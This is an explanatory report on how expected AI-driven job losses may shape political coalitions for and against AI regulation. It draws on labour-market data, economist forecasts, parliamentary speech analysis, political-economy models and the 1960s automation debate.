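# How expected job losses from AI will divide supporters and opponents of AI regulation

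## What the question is and what is known about AI and jobs in late 2026

Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do much of the work of programmers, clerks and customer-service agents, and governments are deciding whether to slow its spread, speed it up or help the people whose jobs it may take. Many of those who press governments on this do so because of how they expect AI to affect their own work. Scholars and campaigners disagree about whether groups organise over job losses they merely foresee or only over those they have already suffered, and whether they then ask for limits on the technology, for money, or for a quicker way to profit from it themselves.

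As of December 2026, AI has caused few measurable job losses, but the heads of large companies forecast heavy ones. It therefore matters a good deal whether groups take sides on AI regulation when losses are threatened or only after they happen. If groups wait for the losses, the main conflict has hardly begun, and today's polls are weak evidence about who will be in it. If the threat is enough, the sides are already forming.

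Exposure is the share of an occupation's or a place's work that AI could affect. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) explains that researchers estimate it from the tasks a job involves and how well AI can do them. Mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders are among the most exposed. Exposure measures only possible change. An exposed proofreader may lose the job, may proofread twice as many pages, or may notice no difference because the publisher never buys the software.

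Displacement is the loss of a job, or of most of the paid work in it, because a machine or an import now does that work. Expected displacement is displacement that people foresee but have not yet suffered. For example, the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), a monthly tally of announced layoffs from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, records the plan. Most of the workers concerned still have their jobs but can expect cuts by 2030.

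### What people can ask for

Fear of losing work can lead people to demand very different policies. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public about six policies, most of which fall into four kinds.

- Restriction slows, conditions or bans the use of a technology. A tax on compute, the processing power that AI runs on, is one example, since it raises the price of automating a task.
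- Compensation pays people for losses. Universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would do this for workers whom AI replaces, and so would better unemployment insurance.
- Retraining prepares workers for other work, or for work with the new technology. The survey's version would support unemployed people who are leaving jobs at high risk of automation.
- Enablement speeds adoption. The survey's "Manhattan Project for AI" would spend roughly $120 billion of federal money a year on AI research and infrastructure, with a 0.7% value-added tax to pay for it.

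The sixth policy, a job guarantee, sits closest to compensation, although it pays people in work.

Sorting the respondents into supporters and opponents of "regulation" hides most of what they think. Among the economists, 71.8% backed retraining and 45.9% rejected the compute tax, according to the summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They split almost evenly on basic income, with 37.4% for it and 38.2% against. Only 13.7% of them supported a job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public. These answers can't sensibly be reduced to a single position for or against regulating AI. One person may want AI to spread as fast as possible and its owners taxed to pay everyone else, while another may want a ban in one profession and no rules for the rest. These two could still vote for the same bill. A coalition, in this sense, is a set of groups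 with different motives that back the same policy.

The opinions people give in polls are also a poor guide to what they will do about an issue. Salience is how much an issue affects their vote, and someone can favour restricting AI but still choose a senator based on petrol prices. Organised pressure is the money, staff, strikes and lobbying that a group puts behind a demand, and a small group with a lot at stake can supply more of it than a large majority that cares a little. The economists in the survey seem to have recognised that support is not enough, since they gave the retraining policy that most of them liked a 10% chance of becoming law.

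### Has AI cost jobs yet?

American unemployment was 4% in November 2026, slightly lower than in October, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, and the Labor Department lowered its earlier counts for September and October by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). CBS News linked the stall to high interest rates and inflation. Layoffs were still low, with new claims for unemployment benefits at 181,000, the fewest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). When employers lay off few people but hire little, most workers keep their jobs while young people struggle to find a first one.

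Employers blame AI for some layoffs. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports the Challenger count of announced job cuts for November. Employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts that month, 28% of the total and more than 16 times the October number. From January to November they cited it for 142,393 cuts, up 160% on the same months of 2025. Total announced cuts fell 41% over the same period, to 692,510, so AI's share grew. Still, the eleven-month total for AI is smaller than the number of people who filed new unemployment claims in a single, exceptionally quiet week.

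These figures may overstate or understate the jobs lost to AI. Some announced cuts never happen. Employers also choose which reason to give, and reorganising around AI sounds better to investors than weak sales. By October these doubts had reached the trade press. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) included advice from Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast that a layoff plan should name the work that AI changes. On the other hand, the count misses companies that simply stop hiring, because they announce nothing.

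The November announcements came from different kinds of companies than earlier ones. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reprints remarks by Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, who pointed to consumer-goods makers and insurers that tie AI to long-term plans for how work gets done. A few large announcements can swing a single month's figures, so November may not mark a trend. If the pattern holds, though, the threat of AI job losses will have reached workers well outside the technology industry.

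Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had YouGov survey 1,250 American workers between 30 July and 4 August 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, roughly 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). The 3% is fewer than forty people, and laid-off workers often cannot know whether AI was the cause. The survey also misses graduates whom nobody hired, because they have no lost job to report.

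The strongest evidence of harm concerns young workers in AI-exposed occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow millions of American workers through June 2026. They found no widespread displacement across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their less exposed peers, compared with a 13% gap in the 2025 version of the study. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

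*The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that from November 2022 to June 2026, young people's employment fell 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose 10% in the other three fifths. The ratio of the two levels (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81) gives the headline 19% gap, so about half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The losses occur only in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to assist.

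It is uncertain whether AI caused the fall in entry-level employment. Chandar's own slides carry the warning "Correlations, not causal", and remote work is a serious rival explanation. The jobs that AI can do are largely jobs that people can do from home, and remote work makes it more costly to train a beginner. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Lambert and Schindler studied job postings and new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They found a correlation of 0.7 between a job's suitability for remote work and its suitability for AI, and concluded that remote work explains the fall better than AI does.

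Firm-level studies, which should show whether AI is reducing junior employment, so far conflict. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) finds that junior employment at American firms that advertised for people to integrate generative AI into their work fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but no link to whether the worker's own firm had adopted AI. Karger and colleagues cite the Danish result and the fact that wages in highly exposed sectors have not fallen, both of which complicate the case that AI is reducing employment. The wider literature is also split, with *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) listing some studies that find a decline in young people's employment or hiring in the United States and Sweden, and others that find no distinctive change after chatbots arrived.

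*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is the newest contrary result. It used the government's household survey to measure unemployment among new American graduates in June, July and August 2026, and found no spike compared with earlier summers and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who say they want a job but are not looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the finding.

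This conflicts with the payroll study less than it seems to. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured who works in exposed occupations, while Fairlie and Wu measured who has no work. A graduate who would have become a junior programmer in 2021 but now manages a shop counts as a loss in the first study and doesn't count in the second. The 10% growth in less exposed jobs suggests that there may be many such graduates. The evidence best fits the view that AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, by an amount that nobody can yet separate from the effects of remote work and a slow market, and has displaced few people who already had jobs. Older evidence is consistent with the last point. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab reported in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that the mix of occupations was broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch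 in November 2022.

### What economists expect

The survey by Karger and colleagues is the most careful collection of expert forecasts. From October 2025 to February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with a record of accuracy and 401 members of the public. Respondents estimated the probability of three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses every freelance programmer, paralegal, clerk and customer-service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counted as having an ability only if it could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a human.

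The economists put the probability of the moderate scenario at 47% and of the rapid one at 14%. If the rapid scenario comes true, they expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress, projects 62.2% for 2050. The economists attribute roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest to ageing and other trends. Nearly half of the fall would come by 2030, which is fast compared with past economic change. They also expect the richest tenth of Americans to hold 80% of the country's wealth by 2050.

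The economists' 80% range for the 2050 participation rate in the rapid scenario is wide, from 45.5% to 61%, and its upper end is close to today's rate. Some in the industry expect far worse, far sooner. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years, while the economists forecast 6% even with rapid progress. The survey closed in February 2026, so the 14% doesn't reflect models released since then.

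Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement about the long run came more from different views on what very capable AI would do to the economy than from different views on how fast AI will improve. Better AI will therefore not end the argument by itself, and for some years people on every side of the regulation debate will be able to find a respectable economist who agrees with them.

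### How researchers estimate the effect of a shock

Much of the evidence on how workers respond politically comes from earlier shocks, such as imports and industrial robots, and it rests on three methods.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Fairlie and Wu used it to compare the change in new graduates' unemployment with the change among older graduates, assuming that the two would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

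Votes come by place, while shocks usually hit industries. A shift-share design turns one into the other by weighting the national change in each industry by that industry's share of local jobs:

local shock = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × national change in that industry's exposure)

A town might have 10% of its jobs in car making and 5% in plastics. Nationally, exposure to robots rises by 30 points in car making, by 20 points in plastics, and not at all in other industries. The town's shock is 0.10 × 30 + 0.05 × 20 = 4 points. A neighbouring town with no jobs in either industry has a shock of zero, and the researcher tests whether the two towns' votes diverged. The national figures help because no single town controls them. The job shares are a weakness, because car towns may also have stronger unions or older voters, and their politics might have changed anyway.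 For AI, researchers can do the same calculation with occupations instead of industries.

An instrumental variable is an outside factor that affects the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. To estimate how Chinese imports changed votes in Ohio, a researcher can use the growth of Chinese imports in Germany, which reflects the growth of Chinese manufacturing and does not depend on events in Ohio.

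## The forecast that opposition will wait for job losses

Americans tell pollsters that they distrust AI, but few have lost a job to it. Andrew Hall, a professor of political economy at Stanford Graduate School of Business, thinks the scarcity of job losses matters more for politics than the distrust. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay that his research lab, Free Systems, published on 13 May 2026, he predicted that a populist backlash would start if unemployment rose by at least two percentage points and the public had a clear story that AI was to blame. Until then, he expects little more than anxiety.

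Hall uses "backlash" only for concrete demands for punitive policies, so a voter who only tells a pollster that she is worried about AI doesn't count.

### Polls and bills in May 2026

Hall begins with the low importance voters place on AI. Blue Rose Research (2026), David Shor's polling firm, surveyed 8,559 people in late January, and AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more over the year than any other issue. When Fox News asked voters in April to name the most important issue in their own words, only 1% gave an answer that Fox filed under "Other", so at most 1% can have said AI. In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026), 1% of 1,500 likely voters in contested congressional districts picked AI as the top priority for Congress.

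These questions set a high bar because each respondent can name only one issue. Housing also got 1% in the Navigator poll, but that doesn't mean voters don't care about rent. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* interpreted Blue Rose's polling the opposite way, reporting that AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion. Both accounts can be true if those three issues ranked even lower. Hall is probably right that few people were basing their votes on AI in May, but AI is rising so fast as an issue that that finding could be out of date within months.

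Hall also found little sign of a backlash in legislation. Using AI coding agents, he collected the AI bills that state legislators had proposed or passed over three years. Many dealt with immediate problems such as child safety and schools. The bills about work mostly limited how employers may use AI to monitor staff or automate hiring and firing decisions. He found no bill, in the states or in Congress, that seriously addressed mass displacement with populist measures. Even Alex Bores, the New York congressional candidate best known for his AI platform, proposed milder interventions than OpenAI and Anthropic had suggested.

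State legislators in the two parties also wanted different policies. Democrats concentrated on surveillance and automated decisions, while Republicans preferred to collect data, encourage employers to report effects on jobs and coordinate workforce planning. Voters in both parties back regulation when asked vague questions, but Democrats want noticeably more intervention when the questions are specific. Hall expects the gap to widen when people debate actual policies. If so, a cross-party coalition against AI will be easiest to hold together before its members have to agree on details.

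Data centres are an awkward case for Hall, because Senator Bernie Sanders and others were already calling for moratoria on building them although unemployment had not moved. Hall leans towards commentator Matthew Yglesias's view that this is mostly residents' usual resistance to big construction projects. That was a fair reading in May, but it was harder to defend by August, when Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described a national movement that crossed party lines. In September, Krugman (2026) wrote in *One More Reason Americans Hate AI* that the local objections had broadened into doubts about the technology itself, and cited a Wall Street Journal poll in which only 28% of Americans wanted AI to move full speed ahead. Hall's own lab, Free Systems, reported in July that Democratic fundraising emails had begun to tie AI to attacks on billionaires.

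Saunders, in *AIPolitics 15*, a newsletter on the politics of AI, anticipated much of this within days of Hall's essay. He agreed that the backlash over jobs had not arrived, but thought a political and cultural one had. The events of the summer show that opposition to AI can grow a good deal without job losses. They don't refute a forecast about job losses, because people can oppose a data centre over noise or electricity prices.

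### Where the two points come from

Hall takes his threshold from research on presidential elections. Recent estimates imply that a one-point rise in unemployment lowers the vote share of the incumbent president's party by about one point. A two-point rise would therefore lower the Republicans' share by about two points in 2028. A loss of that size would have made Trump lose in 2024. A rise of five or six points, as in the Great Recession, would very likely bring what Hall calls "a complete wipeout". At the 10–20% unemployment that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has warned of, Hall thinks the estimates stop being useful and a lasting change in which groups support which party, on the scale of the New Deal realignment, becomes conceivable.

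He calls the two-point figure "obviously arbitrary", and he is right. The estimated relationship is a straight line, with no break at two points. Two points is enough to flip an election as close as that of 2024, and a closer election would have a lower threshold.

The link from votes to policy is even less certain. The estimates describe voters turning against whoever holds the White House, and such voters need not want AI restricted. They could punish a president for 6% unemployment by electing a candidate who promises more data centres. Hall's forecast therefore depends on his second condition, a public story that AI is to blame, and he offers no measure of it. That story may also be slow to form. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, found that unemployment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022, but no faster than in the least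 exposed. These figures would not help a programmer who blames AI for losing her job to prove it.

With unemployment now at 4%, the backlash Hall predicts would start at 6%. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast that same rate under rapid AI progress, so by their estimate even very fast progress would only just trigger it.

The unemployment rate may be the wrong measure, since it counts only people who are looking for work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the rate fell in November because people left the labour market. The labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year. The surveyed economists expect much of AI's effect to come through people leaving the labour market. Displaced workers who retire early or give up looking would not count towards Hall's trigger, but they might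 be as angry as those still looking for work.

Saunders raises the possibility, which he takes from the economist Alex Imas, that unemployment might never rise enough to trigger opposition. As AI makes some goods and services cheap, people may spend the savings on care, teaching and other work they want a human to do, and displaced workers may find jobs there. Many people would then go through a painful change of occupation, but the unemployment rate would barely move.

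### Why the anger could spread beyond the unemployed

Hall's forecast depends on retrospective voting, the theory that voters reward or punish a government for what has happened under it. Such voters only have to notice whether things got better or worse, and don't need to understand AI or economic policy. Predicted job losses give them nothing to judge yet, so on this theory opposition has to wait until the losses happen.

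People who keep their jobs may also react to job losses. About 63% of American adults are in the labour force, so a one-point rise in unemployment puts roughly 0.6% of adults out of work. If half of them had backed the incumbent's party, all of those switched sides, and the newly unemployed voted as often as everyone else, the party would lose about 0.3 points. The estimated loss is about one point. More people are unemployed at some point in a year than at any one moment, which narrows the gap, but many of them will not change their vote. Much of the swing probably comes from people who kept their jobs.

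Hall attributes this observation to a 1973 paper by the economist George Stigler, but Stigler doubted that moderate economic ups and downs shift votes consistently. He was disputing Gerald Kramer's finding that they do in congressional elections. *Fluctuations in U.S. Voting Behavior*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, later applied Kramer's model to the presidential elections from 1916 to 1984 and supported his conclusion.

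A bad economy can affect how people vote even when their own jobs are safe. Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg write in Good Authority's *Sociotropic voting and the media* (2010) that voters' opinions of the national economy correlate with how they vote, while their personal economic experience does not. In *Mecro-Economic Voting* (2014), they argue that people judge the national economy by how people like themselves are doing. When the researchers asked survey respondents to estimate the unemployment rate, the answers followed the economic conditions of similar people and correlated with vote choice. Unemployment in a state also correlated with views of the national economy and support for the president.

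If this is right, the parent of a jobless graduate may turn against AI without losing any money, as Hall expects. But the national unemployment rate would then be a poor guide to when opposition will start. People who mostly know programmers or recent graduates could see heavy job losses while the national rate hardly changes, and they might organise well before it has risen two points. The news media may widen these differences. *update on effects of economy on political attitudes and behavior* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, quotes the argument that people once used well-publicised figures such as the unemployment rate to align their expectations, and that fractured media have made this impossible. If so, it would be harder to establish a single public story that blames AI.

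Voters also respond to losses they only expect. Alt and Lassen (2013), in *Unemployment Expectations, Information, and Voting*, used a panel survey of about 6,000 Danes around the election of September 2011. They told one random group the current unemployment rate and another about plans to tighten the government's budget, then asked respondents to forecast unemployment a year ahead. Because the messages shifted these forecasts, the researchers could use the messages as an instrumental variable to test whether expectations affected votes. They found no sign that party loyalty was producing the forecasts, and concluded that expectations about national unemployment did affect votes. The risk people saw to their own jobs also appeared to matter.

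This is hard to explain if voters respond only to the past. Still, Danish unemployment had roughly tripled since 2008, from 1.5% to more than 4%, so these voters were extrapolating from losses that had already begun. American voters in 2026 would have to react to a forecast supported by much less evidence.

Hall also admits that the estimates come from periods when output and employment mostly rose and fell together, while he is forecasting a boom in which jobs disappear. Christensen, Persson and Schwenk (2025), in *Processing macroeconomic signals*, observe that theories of economic voting often ignore that the economy has several dimensions. Voters might forgive unemployment if growth is strong, but Hall expects them to be furious at being shut out of that growth. His closest analogy is the Industrial Revolution, a period that included the Swing riots of 1830, when English farm labourers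 smashed threshing machines.

Hall also expects their demands to go far beyond what AI companies have offered. OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour week, a public wealth fund and a robot tax, and Anthropic has floated compute taxes and help for workers who lose jobs to automation. These proposals are mostly compensation. After real job losses, he thinks people will demand restrictions as well as far heavier taxes: moratoria on AI in particular sectors, a requirement that workers consent to automation, and perhaps intervention in the structure of the largest AI companies. He cites the New Deal, which Roosevelt's advisers designed under pressure from strikes and from populists such as Huey Long. He thinks the people affected have to win such a settlement themselves, and that companies cannot negotiate one with a movement that does not exist yet.

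### When nobody knows who will lose

People might also stay quiet because they don't know whether they will be among the losers. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, developed this idea to explain why businesses in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed opening the economy to trade, then became the policy's firmest defenders after authoritarian governments imposed it. Fernandez and Rodrik suggested that business owners had not been able to tell beforehand which of them would gain.

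The same logic can produce early or late opposition to AI. Suppose an industry that could adopt AI has 100 identical workers, who know how many of them will gain and how many will lose, but not which ones. They are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result.

In Case A, 40 workers gain $10,000 each and 60 lose $5,000 each. Beforehand, each worker expects:

0.4 × $10,000 − 0.6 × $5,000 = +$1,000

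All 100 accept. Once AI arrives, 60 of them are worse off and object. This is Hall's sequence of quiet, then losses, then backlash.

In Case B, 60 workers gain $5,000 each and 40 lose $10,000 each:

0.6 × $5,000 − 0.4 × $10,000 = −$1,000

In Case B, all 100 object beforehand, although 60 of them would have been glad of AI afterwards. Nobody in either case is irrational or misinformed. The timing of opposition reverses only because Case A has a minority of big winners and Case B has a minority of big losers. The theory therefore can't predict when opposition will come until the distribution of gains is clear.

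It isn't clear whether AI fits Case A. The surveyed economists forecast that rapid progress would concentrate wealth at the top, which resembles Case A's few large winners. But if those winners are mainly owners of AI companies, the average worker may expect to lose, and workers would object in advance. Case A also seems a poor fit for a poll in which 28% want full speed ahead, though some of the other 72% presumably have worries unrelated to work.

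In Case B as it stands, the workers lose $100,000 between them and no one gains. Fernandez and Rodrik studied reforms that fail even though they raise total income, and their example includes a second group that is certain to gain. If the owners are that group here and they gain $500,000, everyone together is $400,000 better off, but the 100 workers still object.

The owners could buy off the workers by promising $10,000 to each of the 40 losers. But Fernandez and Rodrik note that once people know who has won, the majority has a reason to break the promise. The 60 winners could outvote the 40, and workers who foresee this will not drop their objection in return for a promise. One of Hall's proposals fits this problem well. He wants AI companies to commit now to payments that start automatically when measured unemployment reaches a set level.

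Fernandez and Rodrik also argued that a rejected reform tends to stay rejected, because nobody finds out who would have gained. An adopted one reveals its losers, who may then repeal it. A tariff cut needs a political decision, but a company can buy AI software without one, and workers who object must win a strike or a new law to stop it. Many workplaces will therefore adopt AI, which will reveal who gains. In Case B, most of the opposition would then end, because 60 of the 100 would discover that they had done well. In a comment on the article, Ciccone (2004) adds that a reform draws people into the activities that benefit from it, and that they then vote to keep it. So opposition to AI could peak before the job losses and fade afterwards.

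Risk aversion makes opposition start earlier. Suppose that workers care about percentage changes in their income (economists call this logarithmic utility), so that losing a quarter of it hurts more than gaining a quarter helps. In Case A, a worker earning $40,000 still accepts the gamble, because to her it is as good as a certain gain of about $370. A worker earning $20,000 objects from the start, because to him it is as bad as a certain loss of about $210. The break-even income is about $24,500. Fernandez and Rodrik add that a larger reform can strengthen risk-averse people's preference for the status quo, because it increases the uncertainty. The AI industry's forecasts are more extreme than those that have come with most reforms.

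The assumption that nobody knows who will lose is also too strong. Proofreaders and court reporters can see that AI does much of what they do. If 30 of the 60 losers in Case A know in advance that they will lose, they object at once. The other 70 people then face better odds, with 40 gains of $10,000 and 30 losses of $5,000, or an average gain of about $3,570 each, so they favour AI more than before.

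The 30 would lose a vote, but Fernandez and Rodrik's result requires that people have no easy way to turn strong feelings into influence, such as frictionless lobbying. A profession that expects to disappear can strike, sue and lobby, and the 70 have much less reason to spend time or money opposing it. Groups like this don't need to wait for national unemployment to rise before they act.

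## The forecast that opposition will form before job losses

Members of a profession that expects to lose work to AI have a reason to act early if they want to influence how it is introduced, because they have the most leverage while their employer still needs them. Once the employer has bought the software, reorganised the office around it and dismissed the people who did the work, those with the strongest objections no longer work there, and reversing the change would be expensive.

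In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) make the most developed case that opposition is already forming before job losses. They argue that most research on automation deals with a politics of compensation, in which parties debate how to pay or retrain people after machines take their jobs. They contrast this with a politics of adoption, an argument over whether governments should speed up or limit a technology, which can begin before anyone knows who will win or lose.

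The forecast rests on the premise that a technology's effects on workers aren't fixed. The same system can replace a clerk, help her or let her manager watch everything she does, depending on workplace rules, the employer's choices and what the state subsidises. People can also have a grievance long before they lose a job. A translator whose clients now price her work against free machine translation has lost bargaining power, although unemployment figures won't show it.

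Hall expects voters to judge what has happened to them, but this argument doesn't depend on voters. Parties and organised groups could start the fight, and the public could join years later.

### What members of parliament say about AI and work

Chueri and Törnberg looked for the politics of adoption in 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The countries include the United States, Germany, Japan, Brazil, India and Kenya. They chose parliaments whose official records let them link each speech to a speaker and usually a party, so the sample isn't random.

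They first used word lists in many languages to pick out 19,411 speeches that might concern AI or automation. The lists were deliberately broad because a speech missed at this step could not be recovered later. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then classified these speeches and kept 5,317 that connected AI with work. Of those, 3,076 directly discussed jobs, wages, skills or working conditions, and the rest made a looser connection, for example through productivity.

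Gemini also labelled whether each speaker saw AI's effect on work as a threat, an opportunity or both, and recorded up to two responses the speaker favoured. The instructions did not include the speaker's party family or the researchers' hypotheses. A speech that called for free AI courses and limits on automated firing would count once under retraining and once under restriction.

The researchers checked these labels against 538 speeches coded by a person. Gemini agreed with the person on whether a speech concerned AI and work in 97.8% of cases. On the type of response it scored 0.878, where 1 means no missed or wrong labels. On 190 deliberately difficult speeches, coded by a second person, it scored 0.828. Errors of this size can't explain a gap between 55% and 2%, but they could easily change the order of two categories one percentage point apart.

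Enablement made up 55.2% of the responses that speakers favoured, restriction 21.8%, retraining 20.6% and compensation 2.3%, though party families differed sharply. Restriction is a broad category here that includes workers' rights to be consulted as well as bans and robot taxes.

| Party family | What AI means for work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about 90% of speeches, opportunity in under a third | Restriction |
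| Greens | More often a threat | Restriction and enablement about equally |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement |
| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats | Opportunity in 80–86%, threat in about a third | Enablement |
| Radical right | Much the same as the mainstream right | Enablement |

The percentages cover speeches that expressed a clear view, and they can add up to more than 100 because one speech can do both. All the families favoured retraining at similar rates. Retraining suits parties that want faster adoption as well as those that want to protect workers.

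Surprisingly, the social democrats lean towards enablement, even though they are historically the party of organised labour. The radical right does too, although earlier research has found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for it. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that radical-right politicians find it easier to talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind than about workplace rules.

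Parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to favour enabling it, even after the researchers allowed for party family, country and year. Opposition parties leaned towards seeing AI as a threat and favouring restriction. The comparison can't show that taking office changes a party's position. But because governments usually control the legislative timetable, the 21.8% probably overstates how much restriction parliaments will pass.

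The study supports the early forecast less strongly than its headline figures suggest. Hall expects few concrete demands before the losses come, so the tiny share for compensation doesn't count against the forecast. The share for restriction is a better test, but much of it has little to do with displacement. Of the speeches favoring restriction, 36.1% concerned copyright, the creative industries and the media, and 23.7% concerned regulation meant to be compatible with innovation. Safeguards against job loss made up 27.2%, or about 6% of all responses. That is more than twice the share for compensation, but still a small opposition.

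The word lists picked up 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 and 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of these that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches about AI and work therefore tripled from 0.19% of the total to 0.57%, which is still only about one speech in 175.

Chueri and Törnberg acknowledge that speeches are not laws. Coalition bargaining, courts, employers and unions can all affect whether a proposal made in a speech becomes law, and a member of a small opposition party can demand a moratorium without facing any consequences. But the speeches do show that parties had begun to take recognisable sides by April 2026, when few people had lost a job to AI.

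### Why people who expect to lose may lobby first

The economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups often get their way against large ones. A law that protects a group benefits every member, including those who did nothing to win it, so each member is tempted to leave the work to the others. Suppose a rule that keeps AI out of a market is worth $100,000 to each of ten firms, and a campaign for it costs $50,000. Any one of the firms would pay for the whole campaign. If the rule costs 500,000 customers $2 each, none of them will spend an afternoon opposing it.

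Olson's argument, often used to explain why losers fight hard, also implies that most workers will struggle to organise. If 100,000 customer-service agents each expect to lose $10,000, their combined loss is $1 billion. But no single agent can pay for a $5 million campaign, and her $50 contribution won't decide whether it succeeds. Large groups overcome this by offering benefits that only members get, such as legal help or insurance, and an organisation that already does so can start campaigning on AI quickly. Early opposition should therefore come from members of such organisations who can already tell that they will lose, unlike the workers in Fernandez and Rodrik's model, who can't tell in advance.

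In *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying*, Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud (2007) offer a different reason, which they developed to explain why governments give so much help to failing industries. In their model, pressure groups spend money on lobbying to win above-normal profits, but they can lose those profits if newcomers arrive to share them.

Suppose a plant costs $10 million, which its owner cannot recover by closing or selling it. In a shrinking industry, plants earn only enough to cover their running costs, so nobody builds new ones. If the government grants help worth $6 million per plant, the existing owners keep all of it, because no newcomer would spend $10 million to collect $6 million. In a growing industry, newcomers are already building because they expect to earn back their $10 million. The same help would attract more of them, and competition would wipe out most of the gain. Owners in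 the shrinking industry therefore gain more from lobbying. But if the help rose to $12 million per plant, newcomers would enter the shrinking industry too.

For a worker, training can have the same role as the plant. A court reporter has already paid for hers. If a state required courts to use human reporters, few young people would train for a job they expected to vanish, so existing reporters would keep the benefit. The rule could help them even before any reporter had lost a job, provided that potential newcomers also believed the forecast. Such rules work badly for jobs that people can learn in a few weeks, because newcomers would soon compete for the protected work.

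The model also assumes that newcomers can easily enter the growing industry, but very few companies can afford to build the most advanced AI systems. Those that can might keep most of the gains from their own lobbying, so there is less reason to expect the losers from AI to lobby harder than the winners.

### The automation scare of the early 1960s

Americans have already had one long argument about machines and jobs that went well beyond the evidence. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014), many people blamed automation when unemployment rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961, after a ten-month recession. TIME magazine quoted an expert who ranked automation as the country's second most important problem, after peace.

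Congress had held hearings on automation in 1955 and 1960. Most witnesses from industry and government expected no lasting harm, according to Kremen's *MDTA*, a history on the US Labor Department's website. One of them, Walter Buckingham of the Georgia Institute of Technology, said firms did not dismiss displaced workers because they had never hired them, an effect researchers now suspect AI is having. Union leaders were more worried, pointing out that steel output had fallen 3% from its 1959 level while employment in the industry had fallen 12%. They asked for shorter working weeks, longer holidays, larger pensions, earlier retirement and federal help with training, but Kremen lists no demand that would have kept machines out of factories.

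Congress responded by funding retraining. Senator Joseph Clark of Pennsylvania, where unemployment was 10%, introduced one bill, and President Kennedy sent Congress a broader one in May 1961. The Senate passed a compromise by 60 votes to 31, and the House passed a similar version by 354 to 62. Kennedy signed the Manpower Development and Training Act in March 1962. The act paid for courses for unemployed workers and gave some of them an allowance while they trained.

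Kremen writes that the liberals in this coalition wanted to rescue people from unemployment, while the conservatives wanted fewer people on the unemployment rolls. Ginzberg (1996), in *MDTA and CETA*, adds that Vice-President Johnson won over conservative southern senators by telling them the Act would help poor black southerners support themselves and promising that the administration wouldn't publicise this. Ginzberg, who chaired the committee that advised the government on the Act, recalls no strong constituency in either party that had lobbied for it.

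Organised groups lobbied mostly over who would control the money. The American Vocational Association, representing vocational educators, proposed 34 amendments to keep the courses under education officials, and the Senate subcommittee accepted 20 of them. The AFL-CIO, the main union federation, treated retraining as a low priority until the Labor Department's authority over the programme came into question. The building unions feared that government courses would interfere with their own apprenticeships. All of these groups were defending something they already had, as Olson would expect. The workers threatened by automation took little part in the lobbying.

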